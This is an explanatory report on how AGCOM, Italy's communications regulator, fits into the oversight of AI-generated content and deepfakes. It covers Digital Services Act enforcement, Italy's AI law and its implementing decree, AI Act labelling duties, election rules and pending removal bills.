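# AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, and the oversight of AI-generated content

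## AGCOM and its powers before the AI law, 1997–2024

The Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni (AGCOM) is Italy's independent regulator of telecoms, broadcasting, publishing and online platforms. Since 2023 it has also been the country's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for supervising the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA sets the duties of online intermediaries such as platforms and search engines. AGCOM has no general mandate over AI-generated content, and Law 132/2025, Italy's AI law of September 2025, did not give it one. When a deepfake (an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that falsely appears authentic) spreads through a television channel or a social network, AGCOM can use only its existing general powers over channels and networks.

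### The regulator and its board

Parliament created AGCOM with Law 249 of 31 July 1997. In *Allegato n. 1 alla delibera n. 268/23/CONS* (2023), AGCOM calls its design "convergent", meaning that a single body holds the regulatory, supervisory, consumer-protection and sanctioning functions for every communications sector. *L'Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni (AGCOM)* (2020), by the research service of the Chamber of Deputies (Servizio Studi Camera), describes how the work is divided. A commission for infrastructures and networks deals with frequencies, interconnection and the register of communications companies. A commission for services and products handles most content matters, including advertising, the protection of minors on radio and television, the right of reply, online and audiovisual copyright, and equal treatment of parties in political broadcasting. The president and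 all the commissioners form the Council, which can also tell the government when new technology calls for new legislation. A 2011 decree added postal services to AGCOM's responsibilities.

The same decree cut the number of commissioners from eight to four, so the Council now has five members, including the president. The Senate and the Chamber each elect two commissioners by secret ballot. Each senator or deputy may write only one name, which makes it harder for a majority to take both of its chamber's seats. The prime minister proposes a candidate for president in agreement with the minister for economic development, the competent parliamentary committees must approve the candidate by a two-thirds majority, and the head of state signs the appointment decree. A government with a smaller majority than that therefore needs votes from other parties.

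Members serve seven years and cannot be reappointed, unless they first joined to complete a term with less than three years left. Under the 2020 rules, they could not hold another job, a party post or an interest in the sector, and they could not work for communications companies for at least four years after leaving.

Giacomo Lasorella, a lawyer and former deputy secretary general of the Chamber of Deputies, has been president since 2 October 2020. AGCOM's *Curriculum vitae* of Lasorella records 41 of 41 committee votes in his favour in the Chamber and 18 of 19 in the Senate, with one void ballot. Laura Aria, Antonello Giacomelli, Elisa Giomi and Enrico Mandelli took office with him, according to AGCOM's *Insediato il nuovo Consiglio sotto la presidenza di Giacomo Lasorella* (2020). A presidential decree of 28 April 2022 appointed Massimiliano Capitanio, who now holds Mandelli's seat. Under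 AGCOM's *Delibera n. 72/25/CONS* (2025), Capitanio and Giomi sit on the commission for services and products. The board's seven-year term runs from the day it takes office, so it should end in October 2027.

AGCOM's independence is open to some debate. Gherardi, in *Digital Services Act*, an assessment for the Italian civil-liberties coalition CILD, judged the legal and financial safeguards adequate. AGCOM's independence rests on a statute, and the office that handles the DSA is funded by providers' contributions rather than by a ministry. Her main worry was political influence through appointments. She also found no clear account of how AGCOM chose Giulio Votano to direct that office in September 2024, and a freedom-of-information request did not produce the office's budget. Italy also has no specific law on lobbying, which matters because AGCOM regulates large technology companies.

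The events of 2019 and 2020 support her concern about appointments. The previous board's term ended on 25 July 2019, but its successor did not take office until more than fourteen months later. Government decrees kept the old members in place in the meantime, and until March 2020 they could handle only ordinary and urgent business. The statute protects commissioners from dismissal but does less to prevent parliament and the government from delaying their replacement.

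### Coordinator under the Digital Services Act

A decree on youth crime and child safety gave AGCOM its role under the DSA. Article 15 of Decree-Law 123 of 15 September 2023 named AGCOM as coordinator and required other authorities to cooperate with it, including the competition authority and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority (Di Giorgi, 2023, *AGCOM appointed as Italian Digital Services Coordinator*). Parliament converted the decree into Law 159 two months later, and the DSA applied in full from 17 February 2024. AGCOM set up a dedicated office that September.

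Many cases begin with a user. Article 53 of the DSA lets anyone who uses an online service, or an association acting for them, complain to the coordinator of their own country that a provider has broken the regulation. AGCOM adopted its procedure on 22 January 2025, as Apa and Foco (2025), in *AGCOM adopts new regulation on complaints against providers of intermediary services*, report. The user identifies the provider, describes the alleged breach and attaches whatever evidence there is. AGCOM can ask for more, and it can dismiss a complaint that lacks essential information or has no basis. What happens next depends on where the provider has its establishment:

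1. If the provider is in Italy, AGCOM opens sanction proceedings within 45 days and has 90 days from notifying the provider to decide. It can stop the clock for up to 60 days to investigate further.
2. If the provider is in another member state, AGCOM has 60 days to pass the complaint to the coordinator there, with an opinion where it thinks one useful. After that it can only relay news to the complainant.

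AGCOM can investigate a provider within its competence by requiring information and carrying out inspections. A provider that gives false, incomplete or misleading information, fails to reply or refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. The maximum fine for breaching the DSA's substantive duties is 6% of annual worldwide turnover. AGCOM can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the provider complies. It considers the gravity, consequences, duration and repetition of the breach when setting a fine.

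Article 9 covers orders to act against illegal content, and Article 10 covers orders to hand over information about particular users. Both articles set out what an order must contain and require the provider to report what it did in response, but the power to issue the order comes from another law. AGCOM could therefore order a platform to act against an AI-generated video only where another law makes the video illegal and gives AGCOM competence over it.

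AGCOM also accredits trusted flaggers, organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must handle before others. It checks that they have proven expertise in spotting such content, work diligently and are independent of the platforms. It also certifies out-of-court dispute bodies, to which users can take a platform's moderation decisions. The first, ADR Center, handled 2,766 disputes between 18 December 2024 and the end of 2025. It overturned the platform's measure wholly or partly in 83.7% of its decisions, but its rulings are not binding, and AGCOM found that platforms, chiefly Meta, often ignored them.

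### Where AGCOM's authority stops

The DSA gives the lead to the coordinator of the country where a provider is established, which severely limits AGCOM. AGCOM's *Relazione annuale dell'Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni* for 2024 notes that no very large platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) is established in Italy. Many Italian platforms are so small that the DSA exempts them from a good part of its obligations. AGCOM can therefore use the 6% fines mainly against companies that few people have in mind when they worry about deepfakes.

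Very large services also answer to the European Commission. It alone enforces their extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the mass spread of illegal content or interference in elections. The Commission shares enforcement of their other duties with the home coordinator, which must give way once the Commission opens a case. This division matters for AI content because the DSA expressly mentions deepfakes only in Article 35, a systemic-risk provision that AGCOM cannot enforce. The article lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one of the measures a very large platform may take.

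AI services are now coming under the DSA. At the end of August 2026, Italpress reported that the EU had brought ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the regulation (*L'Ue sottopone ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox al Digital Services Act*, 2026). If a chatbot counts as very large, the Commission oversees its systemic risks, however many Italians use it.

AGCOM helps with that work. In October 2023 the Commission's services signed an administrative arrangement with it, described in EU Reporter's *Commission services sign administrative arrangement with Italian media regulator*. The two sides agreed to exchange data, methods and technical tools so that the Commission could better identify systemic risks, including disinformation and harm to minors. The Commission had recently concluded similar arrangements with the French and Irish regulators. The arrangement supports the Commission's enforcement powers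 but does not transfer any of them to AGCOM.

### What the first two years produced

The 2024 report and AGCOM's *Relazione annuale dell'Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni* for 2025 give the following figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 complaints to AGCOM | 8 | about 170 |
| Complaints that AGCOM sent to other coordinators | 7 | 38 |
| Orders that other Italian authorities notified to AGCOM | 0 | 0 |
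| AGCOM's own orders under Articles 9 and 10 | none reported | 2 and 4 |
| Trusted-flagger applications | 4 | 16 |
| Successful applications | 1 (in 2025) | 10 |

According to the English summary of the 2025 report, AGCOM received about 160 complaints and forwarded all of them. The Italian text, which is more detailed and probably more reliable, says AGCOM forwarded 38 and closed the rest as incomplete or unfounded. Of those 38, 34 went to Ireland, three to the Netherlands and one to Luxembourg. None had reached a final outcome when AGCOM wrote the report, although the Irish coordinator had agreed with AGCOM's opinion in one case and passed it to the Commission. AGCOM criticised the arrangement because member states have no common deadline for handling complaints, so a user who disputes an account suspension may stay locked out until the case is closed. AGCOM found no grounds to proceed with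 the only complaint in 2024 against a platform in Italy.

The 2025 orders mostly concerned piracy. AGCOM ordered the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare to block pirate sites and Microsoft to remove them from its search engine Bing. Microsoft complied, but Cloudflare did not, so AGCOM fined it and informed the Portuguese coordinator, because Cloudflare's EU legal representative is in Portugal. AGCOM separately lists another 61 orders from the last months of the year under its revised copyright rules.

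AGCOM issued three of the four information orders to identify the operator of an illegal streaming app. Google answered, the French hosting company OVH answered late, and Cloudflare asked AGCOM to go through American law. The fourth order went to Meta and concerned the protection of minors. Meta replied that Article 10 gave AGCOM no power to open proceedings against it, and AGCOM began a sanction case under its founding law of 1997.

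The reports are almost useless as evidence about AI-generated content. AGCOM sorts complaints by the article of the DSA that the platform allegedly broke, and most concerned disproportionate restrictions, missing explanations or poor internal complaint systems. A complaint about an account closed over a deepfake would be counted with one about an account closed for spam. Neither report gives a figure for AI content, so readers can't tell how common such complaints were.

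Trusted flaggers may be the most likely route for AI content to reach a platform's moderators with some priority. The ten organisations that AGCOM recognised from the 2025 applications work mainly on privacy and the non-consensual sharing of material, on intellectual property, and on fraud. Sexual deepfakes and cloned voices in scams would fall within those fields. In December 2026, Zazoom's *Contenuti illegali online Agcom affida le segnalazioni ai giuristi ebrei con Setteottobre* (2026) reported that AGCOM had since recognised the Italian association of Jewish lawyers and jurists. But AGCOM found that platforms often lacked dedicated channels for flaggers, and that automated processing delayed their reports.

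AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi questioned the value of such counts in *Agcom, un bilancio e le sfide aperte della regolamentazione* (2026). She argued that an authority is better judged by the accounts it gets reactivated, the corrections that appear on time and the illegal advertisements it stops at source. By that standard, the complaints system had achieved little by the end of 2025.

### AGCOM's seats in Europe

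AGCOM has authority over few of the important companies, so it depends on European bodies for much of its influence. The most important of these for platforms is the European Board for Digital Services, where every national coordinator has a seat and the Commission chairs without a vote. The Board advises by adopting opinions and recommendations, and a coordinator that departs from them has to give reasons. The Board cannot fine a platform or order it to remove anything.

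If AGCOM suspects a breach by a platform based elsewhere, it can still ask the home coordinator to assess the matter under Article 58 of the DSA, and that coordinator must reply within two months. If the coordinator does not reply, or the Board disagrees with the reply, the Board can refer the case to the Commission. The home coordinator or the Commission, not AGCOM, makes the decision on the platform.

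AGCOM has been active on the Board, attending all twelve plenary meetings in 2024 and all nine in 2025. About 35 of its employees support the work in some way. AGCOM is also vice-chair of the working group on legal questions, such as who falls under the DSA and in which country a provider counts as established. Those definitions determine which authority handles a case. The Board also contributed to the Commission's cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu.

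For broadcasting and video, the equivalent body was the European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA). Lasorella chaired it for a one-year term in 2023 and was reappointed for 2024, according to IIC's *Giacomo Lasorella* and a profile of the same title by BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators. ERGA gave the Commission expertise and opinions but could not bind national regulators. Its most visible product under AGCOM's chairmanship was a media-literacy campaign before the 2024 European elections. Fourteen public broadcasters carried the campaign, which drew more than 200 million views on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X.

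The European Board for Media Services replaced ERGA in February 2025 under the European Media Freedom Act, and Lasorella has sat on its steering group since that year. The Board has a wider remit than ERGA had. For instance, it can issue opinions on media mergers that affect the EU market and coordinate national measures against broadcasters from outside the EU. Its opinions are still not binding, and in Italy AGCOM decides whether to act against a channel. The Board may have more effect on the next set of rules. In the July 2026 address to Parliament that AGCOM published, Lasorella said AGCOM had contributed to the review of the EU's audiovisual directive in its own name and through the Board's joint position.

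## How Italy's AI law divided oversight, 2024–2026

Article 23 of the Italian government's 2024 AI bill (Senate bill 1146) would have given AGCOM a direct role in labelling AI-generated content. The Senate deleted the article before the bill became Law 132/2025. The law makes two government agencies the national authorities for AI: the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). Labelling duties now come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems and models, and ACN is the authority that can fine an Italian broadcaster for breaching them.

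### The labelling rules in the government's bill

Article 23 would have amended TUSMA, Italy's consolidated law on audiovisual media services. AGCOM already enforces TUSMA, so the new duties would have fallen within its ordinary work.

TUSMA already bans techniques that manipulate news content in a way viewers cannot recognise. One change in the bill would have stated that this ban includes manipulation with AI. This was mostly a clarification, since the existing ban does not depend on the technology used.

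The labelling duty would have covered information content that AI had generated entirely or had altered to present false facts as real. Such content would have needed a visible mark with the letters "IA" (the Italian abbreviation for AI) or, for audio, an announcement. The mark would have had to appear at the beginning and end of the programme and after every advertising break. Openly creative, satirical, artistic or fictional programmes would have been exempt.

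The bill would also have required video-sharing platforms to give uploaders a tool for declaring that a video contained AI-generated or AI-altered material. AGCOM would have written the implementing regulation, and breaches would have led to fines under TUSMA.

The Senate passed the bill without Article 23 on 20 March 2025. The most likely reason for dropping the article is that it overlapped with the AI Act, whose labelling duties were due to apply from August 2026. A broadcaster could have faced two sets of rules for the same deepfake, with different authorities and fines. But EU law probably did not require the Senate to delete the whole article. Article 50(6) of the AI Act preserves other national transparency duties for deployers, meaning people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A broadcaster that makes footage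 with AI is a deployer, so the Senate might have been able to keep a narrower labelling duty.

AGCOM's president, Lasorella, objected to the removal of Article 23 at a parliamentary hearing on 6 May 2025, while the bill was before the Chamber of Deputies. He called the removal a step back. He said AGCOM did not claim general competence over AI and that his concern was media content. He asked parliament to name AGCOM in the law or to admit it to the committee that would coordinate the AI authorities.

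The Chamber amended the bill on 25 June (Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025), and the Senate gave final approval on 17 September (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025). Neither chamber restored the labelling rules.

### What the law gave AgID and ACN

Article 20 of the law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Parlamento italiano, 2025), divides the work between AgID and ACN. AgID promotes AI development and, as notifying authority, accredits and monitors the bodies that check whether AI systems conform to the rules. It is not responsible for reviewing what those systems produce. ACN is the market surveillance authority, which inspects AI systems and fines breaches of the AI Act, and Italy's contact point with the EU institutions. The two agencies jointly run regulatory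 sandboxes, where developers can test systems under supervision.

The law keeps a role for the Bank of Italy, the markets regulator CONSOB and the insurance supervisor IVASS, which supervise certain AI systems in their own sectors because the AI Act provides for this.

A committee in the prime minister's office coordinates the authorities. Its members are the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of the government's digital transformation department. Senior representatives of the three financial regulators take part when the committee discusses matters within their competence. AGCOM has no seat, although Lasorella had requested one. The law requires AgID and ACN to cooperate with independent authorities in general but does not specify how they should do so with AGCOM. A second committee, made up of ministers, may invite other interested parties to its meetings. It steers research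 and promotion, so an invitation would give AGCOM no influence over enforcement.

Article 20(4) of the AI law preserves the competences, tasks and powers of the Garante, and those of AGCOM "as Digital Services Coordinator". ACN therefore cannot use the law to take over AGCOM's work under the DSA, but the paragraph does not expand that work either. It also omits AGCOM's powers over broadcasting, elections and copyright. The omission probably has little legal effect, because those powers rest on other laws that Article 20 does not repeal.

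Two of the law's principles relate to AGCOM's work. Under Article 4(1), the use of AI in news must not harm media freedom and pluralism, or the objectivity, completeness, impartiality and fairness of information. Article 3(4) protects democratic debate from unlawful interference. Neither provision sets a penalty or assigns an authority to enforce it. AGCOM could perhaps cite them when interpreting its existing rules, but it could not fine a channel solely for breaching them.

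The main obstacle to reading more into these principles is Article 3(5), under which the law creates no new duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. AGCOM therefore cannot derive a labelling duty for AI systems from Article 4. People who use AI can still face new obligations. Article 13, for example, requires professionals to tell clients which AI systems they use. The law also created a criminal offence for harmful deepfakes, which prosecutors handle. Parliament could still add a labelling duty to TUSMA later, within the limits of EU law, because Law 132/2025 is an ordinary statute.

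### Who must label what under Article 50

The AI Act's labelling rules apply directly in Italy. They distinguish between providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers. Article 50 also covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, but the following duties matter most for AI-generated content.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
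|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact with people | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it | Help with standard editing; output that does not substantially change the user's input |
| Deployers that make deepfakes | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that does not spoil them |
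| Deployers that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | Text that has had human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

All four duties also have exceptions for certain uses that the law authorises in fighting crime.

A platform's software may be able to read a watermark or metadata that a viewer never sees, so the viewer depends on the deployer's disclosure. That disclosure must be clear and come no later than the viewer's first exposure to the content.

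An Italian newspaper has a legally responsible editor, so under the text exception it can usually publish AI-written articles without a label if a person reviews them. There is no equivalent exception for deepfakes, so a broadcaster that uses a deepfake video of a minister in a news programme must disclose that it is AI-generated, even if an editor has approved it.

The biggest gap in the labelling rules is content posted by private users. Someone who makes a deepfake of a politician for fun and posts it on a personal account is generally not a deployer, so Article 50 does not require them to label it. The provider of the generator must still mark the file, but editing or copying may remove the mark. Article 23's declaration tool would have covered such uploads, but it would have relied on users to be honest. Article 35 of the DSA mentions a similar tool, but AGCOM cannot enforce that article.

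The AI Act caps fines for breaches of Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two.

A 2026 code of practice is meant to help companies comply with Article 50. The drafts had one part for providers, on marking and detection, and another for deployers, on labelling deepfakes and public-interest text. Signing the code is voluntary, but a broadcaster that doesn't sign must still follow Article 50 and may have to show in some other way that its labels are good enough.

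The duties had barely begun to apply by the end of 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The EU's official journal, the Gazzetta ufficiale dell'Unione europea (2026), published the regulation on 24 July. *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, dates the Article 50 duties to 2 August 2026. The duty to add machine-readable marks may have started later for generators already on the market, because the Commission's original omnibus proposal included extra time for them.

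### Who enforces Article 50 in Italy

Law 132/2025 named the authorities in Article 20 but left their detailed powers to later decrees. Article 24 gave the government twelve months to adopt those decrees and required it to grant the AI Act's supervisory powers to the named authorities, within the limits of their designation. The government therefore had little room to make AGCOM a market surveillance authority by decree.

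The cabinet approved two draft decrees on 10 June 2026, one on liability and police use of AI and the other on the authorities' powers. The journalist Federica Meta (2026) reported in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti* that the drafts gave central roles to AgID and ACN. The government sent the second, draft decree 421 (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026), to the Senate on 3 July and asked for an urgent examination, although several required opinions had not yet arrived.

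Article 5 of the draft lists five market surveillance authorities:

| Authority | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| ACN | AI systems in general |
| Bank of Italy | Certain high-risk systems in banking and credit |
| CONSOB | Certain high-risk systems in investment services |
| IVASS | Certain high-risk systems in insurance |
| Garante | Certain high-risk systems in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes |

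This list largely settles who enforces Article 50. The duties to label deepfakes and mark AI output apply whether or not a system is high-risk, and the other four authorities oversee only high-risk systems. The explanatory report confirms that ACN remains competent for systems that are not high-risk, even when a bank or the police use them, though in those cases it must cooperate with the relevant authority. If a television channel fails to disclose a deepfake, ACN therefore handles the breach of the AI Act, even though AGCOM supervises the channel for almost everything else.

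ACN does not supervise every provider, because the draft preserves the powers of the European Commission's AI Office. These include Article 75 of the AI Act, which lets the AI Office supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as is the case for many of the best-known chatbots and image generators. ACN is therefore more likely to deal with Italian deployers and smaller providers than with a large American AI company whose output lacks watermarks.

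AGCOM does not appear in Article 5 or in Article 7, which deals with cooperation agreements. Article 7 does require the market surveillance authorities to coordinate with the fundamental rights bodies that Italy has notified under Article 77 of the AI Act. Even if AGCOM were one of those bodies, that status would help it little with deepfakes, because Article 77 mainly gives access to documents about high-risk systems. In its comments on Article 12, which covers the coordination committee, the explanatory report repeats that AGCOM keeps its powers as Digital Services Coordinator.

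AGCOM's most useful route may be Article 16 of the draft, which lets ACN open a case after a serious incident, a complaint that is not manifestly unfounded, a report from another authority or ACN's own checks. If AGCOM finds an unlabelled deepfake while monitoring a channel, it can report the channel to ACN and separately consider whether the broadcast breaks TUSMA. Viewers can also complain to ACN, under a procedure that its director general must set.

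For minor breaches, ACN can order the offender to stop or publish a statement naming it, instead of imposing a fine. If the offender ignores the order, ACN can fine it up to a third more than for the original breach, within the overall maximum. Fines for individuals are half those for companies. The proceeds return to ACN through the state budget, with priority for supervision under the AI law. This could help pay for supervision, but it also gives the agency a financial interest in imposing fines.

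The opinions arrived over the summer, including Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), dated 14 July. The cabinet gave final approval on 4 August. According to noze, the changes to the two decrees mainly concerned biometric data, local authorities and the Garante's powers, and did not change the structure of national authorities.

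Draft 421 became Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, three days before the twelve-month deadline. It came into force on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*. The draft had 51 articles, and the final text has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). ACN keeps the same general role in the adopted decree, according to Studio Cataldi. Article 20(4) of Law 132/2025 still protects AGCOM's DSA powers.

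Article 50 duties began to apply in August, but Italy's detailed rules on inspections and fines came almost twelve weeks later. Although ACN was already the designated authority, it would have struggled to bring a case before the decree gave it a sanctioning procedure.

### Should AGCOM have a larger role?

The best argument for the present arrangement is that the AI Act is mainly a product law. The same image generator can serve a broadcaster, an advertising agency and a bank, so it makes sense for one authority to decide whether the tool marks its output properly. ACN also has technical expertise that a media regulator would need to build or buy. In its explanatory report, the government defends the decree as a way to keep the national rules unified and easy to understand.

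Overlapping powers could leave a company with instructions from two Italian authorities on how to mark the same file. Another bill would have given AGCOM powers over AI. A parliamentary text on the website of Deputati PD, the Democratic Party's group in the Chamber, warns that these powers could conflict with those of AgID and ACN under Article 20, and with those of the European AI Office. It also objects that the bill left important technical standards undefined.

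The case for AGCOM is strongest where enforcement involves judging news or political speech. Whether a watermark works is a technical question, but enforcement can also require deciding whether a video of the prime minister is "evidently" satirical. ACN is a government agency whose director general the prime minister appoints and can remove. Under draft decree 421, the prime minister also sets the rules for ACN's inspections by decree, on the agency's own proposal.

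The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes criticism of this choice in *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*. In its opinion on the bill, the European Commission stressed that AI supervisors need full functional and operational independence, and Cleary Gottlieb cites the Garante as an example of an authority with such guarantees. AGCOM is also independent by law. Despite the political bargaining over its appointments, a government cannot simply replace its president after an unwelcome decision.

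AGCOM also knows the broadcasters and already deals with platforms under the DSA. Its AI committee produced a report in 2026. The explanatory report to draft 421 justifies the role of the financial regulators and the Garante partly by their specific know-how, and the same could be said of AGCOM and the media. But the AI Act expressly provides for financial and data protection authorities to supervise certain high-risk systems, and it makes no similar provision for media regulators.

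On balance, the case for making AGCOM a general AI authority is weak, and Lasorella did not argue for it. There is a much stronger case for giving AGCOM a seat on the coordination committee for discussions of media content. This would cost little, create no new fines and give ACN advice from a regulator that knows the sector. Parliament could also give AGCOM a limited labelling power over broadcasters, provided it specified which authority acts first.

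AGCOM has contributed to the review of the EU's audiovisual directive, which could also give it a role in overseeing AI-generated content. If the revised directive included duties on such content, Italy would probably write them into TUSMA, and AGCOM would enforce them as a media regulator without any change to Law 132/2025.

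## Deepfakes, disinformation and elections, 2017–2026

AGCOM began working on online disinformation before deepfakes were common, mostly by persuading platforms to cooperate. During an election campaign it can give orders to broadcasters, but it has very little power over a false video on a social network. Parliament made harmful deepfakes a crime in 2025, but by December 2026 it had not passed any of the bills that would let AGCOM have them removed.

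### From voluntary talks to campaign rules

In November 2017 AGCOM set up a technical table on pluralism and accuracy in online information. This was a forum where platforms such as Google and Facebook met publishers, broadcasters and other interested groups. Before the general election of March 2018 it produced voluntary guidelines that asked platforms to give all parties equal access to their campaign tools.

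AGCOM's 2018 report on disinformation strategies described false content as the product of a supply chain: someone creates a story, networks of accounts spread it, and someone gains money or political influence from it. This description still applies to deepfakes, because although AI has made the first step much easier, a fake still has to spread to affect a vote.

Stegher (2023) describes AGCOM's approach online as voluntary and concludes that neither Italy nor the EU had responded adequately to the use of social networks in campaigns.

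AGCOM's binding election powers come from par condicio, Italy's rules on equal media access for political parties. The main statute is Law 28 of 2000. During a campaign, broadcasters must treat competing parties equally in debates and other political programmes, and their news must be impartial. AGCOM can act on its own initiative or on a complaint, and must decide within 48 hours. It can order a channel to give airtime to the disadvantaged side, broadcast a correction or announce that it broke the rules.

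*La «par condicio» televisiva revisited*, by AGCOM's president, Lasorella (2025), describes new criteria for monitoring pluralism on television during campaigns. AGCOM and the parliamentary committee that oversees the public broadcaster RAI have developed these criteria since the 2024 European elections.

If a news programme showed a fake clip of a candidate as real, AGCOM could use these powers to order a correction, and it could also apply TUSMA's ban on manipulated news. These powers are of little use online. Law 28 covers broadcasters and, to a lesser extent, newspapers, and it predates social networks and generative AI. AGCOM's regulations for recent campaigns also call on video-sharing platforms to counter disinformation, but platforms have no airtime for AGCOM to rebalance. In its *Segnalazione al Governo* (2023), AGCOM asked the government to revise the law on political communication.

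AGCOM has stronger powers over some videos on foreign platforms. Under TUSMA and a regulation it adopted in 2023, it can restrict videos aimed at the Italian public even if the platform is established in another member state. It can do so to protect minors or consumers, or to counter incitement to hatred or violations of human dignity. A sexual deepfake of a candidate could well qualify, but a fake speech about taxes probably would not.

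### The Commission's election guidelines

The European Commission published election guidelines for very large platforms in March 2024, under the systemic-risk provisions of the Digital Services Act. They recommend that platforms clearly label deepfakes and other deceptive AI-generated content. Services that can generate such content should add watermarks or other machine-readable signals and test how their systems could be misused in an election. The guidelines also recommend that platforms prepare an incident-response procedure and keep in contact with national authorities during the campaign.

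A platform does not have to follow the guidelines, but if it chooses other measures, it may have to show the Commission that they reduce the risk equally well. In April 2024, before the European elections, the Commission ran an exercise on fictional election incidents with platforms and national coordinators.

The DSA elections toolkit, from February 2025, is for the coordinators themselves. It collects good practice on bringing platforms, election authorities and civil society together before a vote, informing the public, monitoring risks and responding to incidents. AGCOM's formal role in both documents comes from its cooperation with the Commission and its seat on the European Board for Digital Services. In an Italian election, AGCOM would also put the toolkit into practice, but the toolkit gives it no power to remove content.

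A separate EU regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label and identify their sponsor. In December 2026 the Greens and Left Alliance (AVS), an opposition group, presented 23 measures against bots, deepfakes and opaque algorithms. According to Zazoom's *Elezioni 2027 Avs presenta il piano per la par condicio digitale* (2026), AVS criticised Italy's lack of penalties for political advertising and its delay in implementing European rules.

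### Deepfakes in Italian politics

Two political deepfakes from 2026 differed in how believable they were. In July, Instagram accounts including Roberto Vannacci's own posted an AI-generated video of the politician and former general as a Roman commander ordering the execution of his opponents, who were tied up in an arena. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had recently denounced a fake image that put her face on the body of a woman in underwear. The Vannacci video caused a political row but was unlikely to convince anyone that the scene was real, while the image of Meloni was more plausible.

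Democratic Party leader Elly Schlein responded by inviting all parties to promise not to use AI to attribute invented words or facts to opponents. Meloni agreed within hours, according to Sky TG24's *Elezioni, patto Meloni-Schlein* (2026). The promise has no enforcement mechanism, and it's unclear whether it would cover something as obviously fictional as the Roman video. In September, Meloni warned young party members about manipulation before the 2027 election. A column in il Giornale, *Moratoria contro i deepfake* (2026), argued that her warning could lead to a moratorium covering every party.

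The Chamber of Deputies' guidelines on AI bar its members from spreading unlabelled deepfakes, according to Zazoom's *IA e Parlamento istruzioni per l'uso* (2026). The guidelines do not apply to candidates who are not deputies, or to anonymous accounts that support a party.

### The criminal offence

Article 26 of Law 132/2025 added Article 612-quater to the criminal code. A person commits the offence by spreading images, video or voices that someone has falsified or altered with AI, if three further conditions are met:

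- the person shown or heard did not consent
- the material could deceive people about whether it is genuine
- its distribution causes that person unjust harm.

The offence carries one to five years in prison. It requires sharing the deepfake, and an obvious parody should fall outside it because it would not deceive anyone.

Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim before they can proceed. They can act without one if the offence is connected to another that does not need a complaint, if the victim is incapable because of age or illness, or if the target is a public authority attacked because of its functions. They might therefore be able to prosecute a fake about a minister's official decisions without a complaint, but would usually need one if the target were a candidate who holds no office.

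The Italian Parliament's text also raises the penalty for an existing election offence. Article 294 of the criminal code punishes anyone who uses violence, threats or deception to stop a person exercising a political right, or to make them exercise it against their will. If the deception involves AI, the penalty is now two to six years in prison. Prosecutors can pursue this offence without a complaint from the candidate, but it is harder to prove. They would have to connect the video to its effect on voters, and a false quotation that only damages a candidate's reputation may not be enough.

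### Three bills that would give AGCOM removal powers

The most ambitious election proposal is bill 2212, which the Democratic Party deputy Anna Ascani and colleagues presented in January 2025. It would ban creating and distributing deceptive AI content aimed at voters from the day an election or referendum is called. The ban would cover false material about candidates, elected politicians and parties, and other false representations that could distort the campaign.

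*Modifica alla legge 4 aprile 1956, n. 212, e altre disposizioni* (Ascani, Braga and colleagues, 2025) would also require a watermark and a visible label at the beginning and end of AI content. The drafting is confusing because one paragraph applies the labelling duty to the same deceptive content that the bill bans. According to the explanatory report, the duty covers all AI-generated content.

The removal procedure would work as follows:

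1. The victim asks the website or platform to remove the content and sends the request to AGCOM at the same time.
2. The website or platform has 24 hours to act.
3. If it does nothing, AGCOM issues an interim order without first hearing the other side.
4. The recipient has 30 minutes to comply.

AGCOM could order internet providers to block domain names and IP addresses, including future addresses that give access to the same content. It could also order public notices that the content was false. Anyone who spread deceptive AI content to distort a campaign could face one to four years in prison.

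Two later bills deal with deepfakes in general.

| | Bill 2212 | Bill 2580 | Bill 2927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented | 23 January 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 11 May 2026 |
| Scope | Elections and referendums | All deepfakes | All deepfakes |
| Who could request removal | Victims | Users, through a platform's reporting system | Anyone |
| Platform's deadline | 24 hours | None in the bill | 2 hours for sexual or nude content; 24 hours otherwise |
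| AGCOM's strongest measure | Blocking domains and IP addresses | Blacking out a platform until it complies | Blocking domains and IP addresses |
| Satire | Exempt in broadcasts and streaming if clearly disclosed | No specific rule | Allowed with a notice throughout, unless sexual or nude |

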